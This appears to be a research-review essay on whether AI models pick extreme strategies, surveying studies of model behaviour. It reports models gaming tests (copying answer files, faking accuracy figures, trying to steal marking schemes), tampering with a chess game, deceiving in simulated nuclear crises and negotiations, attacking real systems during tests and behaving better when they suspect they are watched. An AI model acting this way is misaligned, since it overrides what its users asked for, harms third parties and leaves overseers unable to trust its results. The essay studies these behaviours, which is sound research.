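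Human knowledge makes this kind of search feasible by suggesting what to try. Suppose a proof needs 200 steps, and a model suggests the right one 30% of the time. It would write the whole proof correctly about once in $10^{105}$ attempts. If a checker could confirm that each step was right before the model went on, the model would need only about 670 suggestions. The search is harder in practice, because checking that a step is valid is much easier than checking that it helps complete the proof. But even a modest ability to suggest and judge ideas can let a system solve problems it would almost never solve in a single attempt.

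The example also affects what would count as evidence against Byrnes. When a commenter asked what would change his mind, he said he might be confused by a decent model whose results had a probability of around $10^{-100}$ under its base model, even with the cleverest possible sampling. The sampling condition matters because step-by-step selection can reach answers that a single attempt almost never would. Nobody has published such a comparison for the models that produced the 2026 results. It is also unclear how much of their skill came from pretraining rather than from reinforcement learning on checked answers.

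The results make it hard to argue that language models can take only small steps beyond human data. They are compatible with Byrnes's other possibility, that developers get further by adding selection by outcomes. But that selection can be limited to proofs, and superhuman mathematics has not required a search through ways of influencing the world. Claude also strayed from its assigned tasks. It found the 3SUM algorithm while assigned to check and improve cryptographic constructions, and an earlier, failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis led to a different new result, which Anthropic describes as an unintended byproduct of the request.

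Yudkowsky draws a darker conclusion from the Riemann proof. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he says the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. A search for better training methods might involve only code and test scores, and so stay within its subject as strictly as a search for proofs does. But the AI it produced could act in any domain, and its behaviour would depend on what those tests had measured.

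## What models do when an extreme strategy would pay

Outside mathematics, cheating or ruthlessness can often help a model reach its goal. If models plan the way people typically do, they should still choose such extreme strategies about as rarely as people would in the same position, and training on outcomes shouldn't change that rate much.

A model could fail this test for different reasons. Suppose the AI that runs the grocery shop relabels some expired meat. Changing the situation slightly would help to show why:

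| If the main cause is | the AI should |
|---|---|
| a human vice | relabel about as often as shopkeepers in the same position, and less often when it plays a scrupulous character |
| a habit of finishing tasks | relabel less often when told that it may miss its target, even if relabelling would still pay |
| a comparison of outcomes | stop when relabelling no longer pays, and start again when it does |

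These causes can overlap. People cheat partly because they expect to gain from it, and a model might compare outcomes in one situation and act from habit in another. A single incident therefore rarely shows which cause explains the behavior.

### Ordinary choices

Models differ from people even in choices that harm nobody. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. In each round, the player picks one of six potions and guesses which two or four ingredients it needs and in what order. After 144 rounds of free choice, a surprise test covers every potion.

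People worked through the potions and often rehearsed the recipes in a cycle, apparently because they wanted to learn them, although nobody paid them to. Most models found one recipe that worked and kept repeating it, or did badly throughout. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the game but did worse on the surprise test. Molinaro and colleagues call this reward hacking. That seems too strong, since repeating a known recipe breaks no rule, and the behavior looks more like a habit of collecting successes.

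Gemini 2.5 Pro explored in a much more human-like way and got nearly every recipe right in the test. But every model differed more from the person it played most like than people differed from their own closest match. This was true even of Centaur, which was fine-tuned on psychology experiments. Telling GPT-5 and Gemini to act like the student participants made little difference.

Models also invent different goals than people do. In *Mind the Gap* (Lu, Song and colleagues, 2026), 176 people and GPT-4o made up ways to pass the time in a room full of everyday objects. Relaxation and household activities made up 32% of people's ideas but only 5% of the model's, even when it had a profile of each person's values. Mental or artistic activities made up 74% of the model's ideas. When someone else was in the room, 58% of people's ideas involved more than one player, but the model suggested far fewer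 of these. Other people rated the model's ideas as more fun and more novel.

Some of this gap may arise because what people write about differs from what they do. Few people write about an afternoon spent tidying a shelf, for example. If so, even a perfect imitator of human writing would differ from people, which is a problem for premise 3, that plans drawn from human data are human-typical.

Models can also overestimate how closely people follow average payoffs, a difference that matters more for extreme strategies. Suppose someone can have $5 for certain or an even chance of $11. The gamble is worth $5.50 on average, but many people would take the $5. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict people's choices in nearly 10,000 problems of this type. When GPT-4o reasoned in writing first, its predictions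 had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always taking the higher average payoff, compared with 0.48 for people's real choices. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to people's real choices than its predictions for people had been.

The written reasoning seems to cause much of this. For GPT-4 Turbo, the correlation with the rule was 0.93 with written reasoning and 0.41 without it. When it writes out its reasoning, the model calculates which option pays more, even when its task is to predict the choices of a person who wouldn't. GPT-4o did almost the same when asked to make the choices as a participant, which is a small, harmless case of choosing by comparing outcomes.

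Liu and colleagues suggest that models overestimate how rational people are because editing removes mistakes and faulty logic from much published text. People make the same mistake when they infer what someone wants from a choice, because they assume the choice was rational. GPT-4o's inferences correlated with theirs at 0.97, so the models may have learned people's mistaken idea of how others decide.

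### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied much higher stakes, though only in simulation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announcement, and the options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

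In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing badly. The models also deceived each other. Claude usually did what it had announced when little was at stake, which built trust, but once it was using nuclear threats or weapons, its actions were often more aggressive than its announcements.

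Payne had no human players to compare with the models. The models' conduct looks very unlike that of real countries, none of which has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but people might also use nuclear weapons more freely against an imaginary country. Payne adds that the long record of restraint may be partly due to luck. A 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, which he cites, makes a fairer comparison. In a simulated crisis between the United States and China, language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts.

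Yet the models reasoned about credibility, reputation and windows of opportunity, as nuclear strategists have done for decades. Payne notes that much Cold War writing on strategy treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. The models may therefore have imitated quite faithfully the people who wrote about nuclear war, rather than those who had to decide whether to start one.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the situation. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every match against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its matches. This is consistent with the model comparing outcomes, because restraint can guarantee defeat when there is a deadline. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, which may explain part of the change.

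Even then, GPT-5.2 kept some restraint. It described its strikes as limited to military targets and never chose all-out nuclear war, although random accidents built into the game twice escalated its choices to that level. It seems that a large enough advantage could outweigh its restraint. The models' refusal to concede anything is harder to explain as a comparison of outcomes, since a small loss is better than a large one. Payne suggests that the models may have thought any concession would ruin their reputation, or that training makes escalation easier to learn than giving in.

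### Cheating on tests

Programming tasks give more direct evidence because researchers can record exactly what a model did to get its score. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a weakness in how a task is scored, instead of doing the task as intended. It largely overlaps with what Turner calls specification gaming.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, reports that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 0.7% of attempts on one large set of tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it cheated in about 30% of attempts, more than 43 times as often, and on one of those tasks it cheated every time. One likely reason is that o3 could see the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, which made the program easier to get around and may have prompted o3 to try. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder.

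A year later, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one task, the model put code into its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR was trying to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that the model could complete with a 50% success rate, but the cheating was common enough to make the estimate unreliable. It was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

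MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) collects further cases. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode test, often by trying to steal the marking scheme. An AI auditor judged that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions to a set of programming problems came from finding a known answer.

Programmers look up known answers every day, so the second case may be ordinary human conduct that defeats the purpose of a test. But skilled programmers seem unlikely to try stealing the marking scheme four times out of five, though that is a guess without a trial of people on the same tasks.

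*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested when models cheat by giving 13 of them tasks they could also do honestly. In one task, o3 had to find certain entries in a large log file, which takes about eight steps. It noticed an answer file that the instructions hadn't mentioned and copied the answers in two steps. When Thaman removed access to that file, o3 solved the task honestly.

So o3's cheating was a shorter route, not a response to being stuck. This fits either a habit of using whatever finishes the job or a comparison of the effort involved. Across the benchmark, closing such loopholes cut cheating by almost 88% without making the models less successful. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, much as people are more tempted to cheat when honest work isn't getting them anywhere.

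The excuses also resembled human ones. One task required a model to train a small machine-learning system and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking program and found that it never opened the trained system. It then submitted an empty file with made-up accuracy figures, and its reasoning stated that it was prioritizing a valid submission because time was short. The model openly gave a reason in 72% of the cheating episodes. Open excuses fit a learned habit better than a secret plan, but the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that drove its choice.

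### Whether training on outcomes makes it worse

The same benchmark also bears on the other half of the prediction, that training on outcomes shouldn't change much. Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same design and pretraining as R1-Zero, cheated only 0.6% of the time. V3's post-training relied mainly on fine-tuning with examples, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

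A 23-fold difference is hard to reconcile with the prediction, but Thaman points out that the two models differ in all of their post-training, not just in whether it included reinforcement learning. V3 may have learned to behave well from examples that R1-Zero never saw, which would explain part of the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 presumably had plenty of reinforcement learning too, yet it scored zero, so frequent cheating isn't inevitable. With fewer than 100 runs per model, though, its true rate could be a few percent.

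Thaman also cites a 2025 chess test by Palisade Research, in which models that could control a computer had to beat a powerful chess engine. Reasoning models are trained to think at length before they answer, and some of them, including o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, sometimes tampered with the game unprompted. Earlier models such as GPT-4o did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. A reasoning model can reach that conclusion by itself, which suggests that longer reasoning helps a model compare fair play with cheating. Training on outcomes may also have made the reasoning models more determined to win, and the test can't separate these two effects.

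Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, followed a single model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its post-training. They used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks that look for reasoning about things like avoiding shutdown, making copies of itself or hiding bad behaviour. Another AI model judged whether each answer contained such reasoning:

| Stage of training | Answers with such reasoning |
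|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on examples | 25.0% |
| After training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.2% |
| After 200 steps of outcome-based reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| After 800 steps | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Outcome-based training evidently doesn't make a model steadily more inclined to seek power. That makes sense if the rewards come from problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming, where avoiding shutdown earns no reward. Much of the early rise also happened before reinforcement learning began, and a larger model in the same family had a lower rate after reinforcement learning than before it.

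The numbers are uncertain, and they measure writing about avoiding shutdown, which is much easier than doing it. A second AI judge agreed with the first on 88% of the final model's answers but on only 55% of those from the version with the highest rate. Alparslan and colleagues also limited answers to 1,024 tokens. If the later versions reasoned for longer, some may have hit the limit before stating a plan, which would lower their rate.

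Taken together, these results suggest that what matters is what the training rewards, more than whether it rewards outcomes at all.

### A dishonest business and attacks on real systems

In a 2026 test by the company Andon Labs, Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated business, much like the grocery shop in the earlier examples. It fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. A model doesn't need to search through thousands of plans to think of either, because people have done both in business for centuries and written about them at length. Both override other people's interests, but they may be too common among people to count as extreme strategies.

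A model can show a vice common among traders far more often than traders do. To tell whether Opus 4.6 was imitating a crooked trader, researchers would need to know how often people with the same goal and the same chance of getting caught would do what it did. They could also check whether it kept lying when a lie could not get it a better price. If it did, that would suggest the lying came from habit or an adopted character rather than calculation.

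*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes the most serious cases, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems on four occasions during security tests. The instructions said everything was simulated, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done.

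The UK government's AI Security Institute investigated a separate case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). During one of the institute's tests in July, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and used deception to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not reduce the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

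We can learn more from the replay than from the incident. A professional hired to test a company's security would normally stop on learning that the target was a stranger who had never agreed to it, so the model doesn't seem to have acted as a human in that job typically would. It also doesn't seem to have weighed the harm against the benefit, because clearer information about the harm made no difference. A habit of finishing the task would explain its behavior, and so would comparing plans only by their success at the task. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by making it obvious that an attack would not help and seeing whether the model still attacked.

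The replay also supports a critic's objection to Pope and Belrose, that an AI can learn to judge what is moral without learning to care about it. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better partly because they suspected they were being watched.

### Consistent or erratic failures

A system that picks extreme strategies by comparing outcomes should do so fairly consistently, since the highest-scoring plan usually stays the same from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models' failures are. They gave each model the same task many times and divided its error into two parts:

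$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad \text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance measures how much its results scatter around that average. Error is the square of the bias plus the variance, and incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose a shop needs 100 litres of milk, and an AI's orders average 120 litres with a standard deviation of 10. Its error is 400 + 100 = 500, and its incoherence is 20%. If a better AI's orders average 102 litres with the same standard deviation, its error is 4 + 100 = 104, but its incoherence is 96%.

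The researchers tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from inconsistency. This was also true when comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Model size had a less consistent effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less erratic on easy questions but equally or slightly more erratic on the hardest ones.

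In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making the networks larger reduced their bias faster than their variance. They seemed to learn the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

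*Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post by RobertM, argues that the measurements don't support this conclusion. As in the milk example, an AI can score as more incoherent just because it makes fewer systematic mistakes. A superhuman system whose tiny remaining errors were all random would score near 100% on incoherence, despite performing very well. RobertM also thinks that in most of the experiments, errors became more consistent as models grew, or stayed as consistent as before.

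In the comments on that post, the researchers accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and said they had measured only how consistent errors are across attempts. They defended the finding about task length as very robust. They also argued that it would be safer if a model's unwanted aims differed from one attempt to the next, because copies of the model would be less likely to all pursue the same aim.

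*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* disputes the explanation for the task-length finding. A long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one, so the extra scatter might come from the questions and not from the models. If so, users would still see more erratic mistakes on long tasks, but those mistakes would be weaker evidence about whether the models have stable goals.

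The finding also has an important exception. Hägele and colleagues believe that the scoring in their tasks matched what they wanted, and they worry that consistent errors would dominate where it doesn't. Reward hacking happens in exactly those cases. Count a cheating attempt as an error of 1 and an honest attempt as 0. If a model cheats on a task with probability $p$, then

$$\text{bias}^2=p^2,\qquad \text{variance}=p(1-p),\qquad \text{incoherence}=1-p$$

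The incoherence is 99% on a task where a model cheats 1% of the time, 20% where it cheats 80% of the time, and zero on the RE-Bench task where o3 cheated in every attempt. Such regular cheating is not a random slip, but it doesn't prove that the model compared outcomes, since a strong habit can be just as regular. Combining several attempts reduced the scatter in Hägele's tests, but it wouldn't reduce cheating that happens in every attempt.
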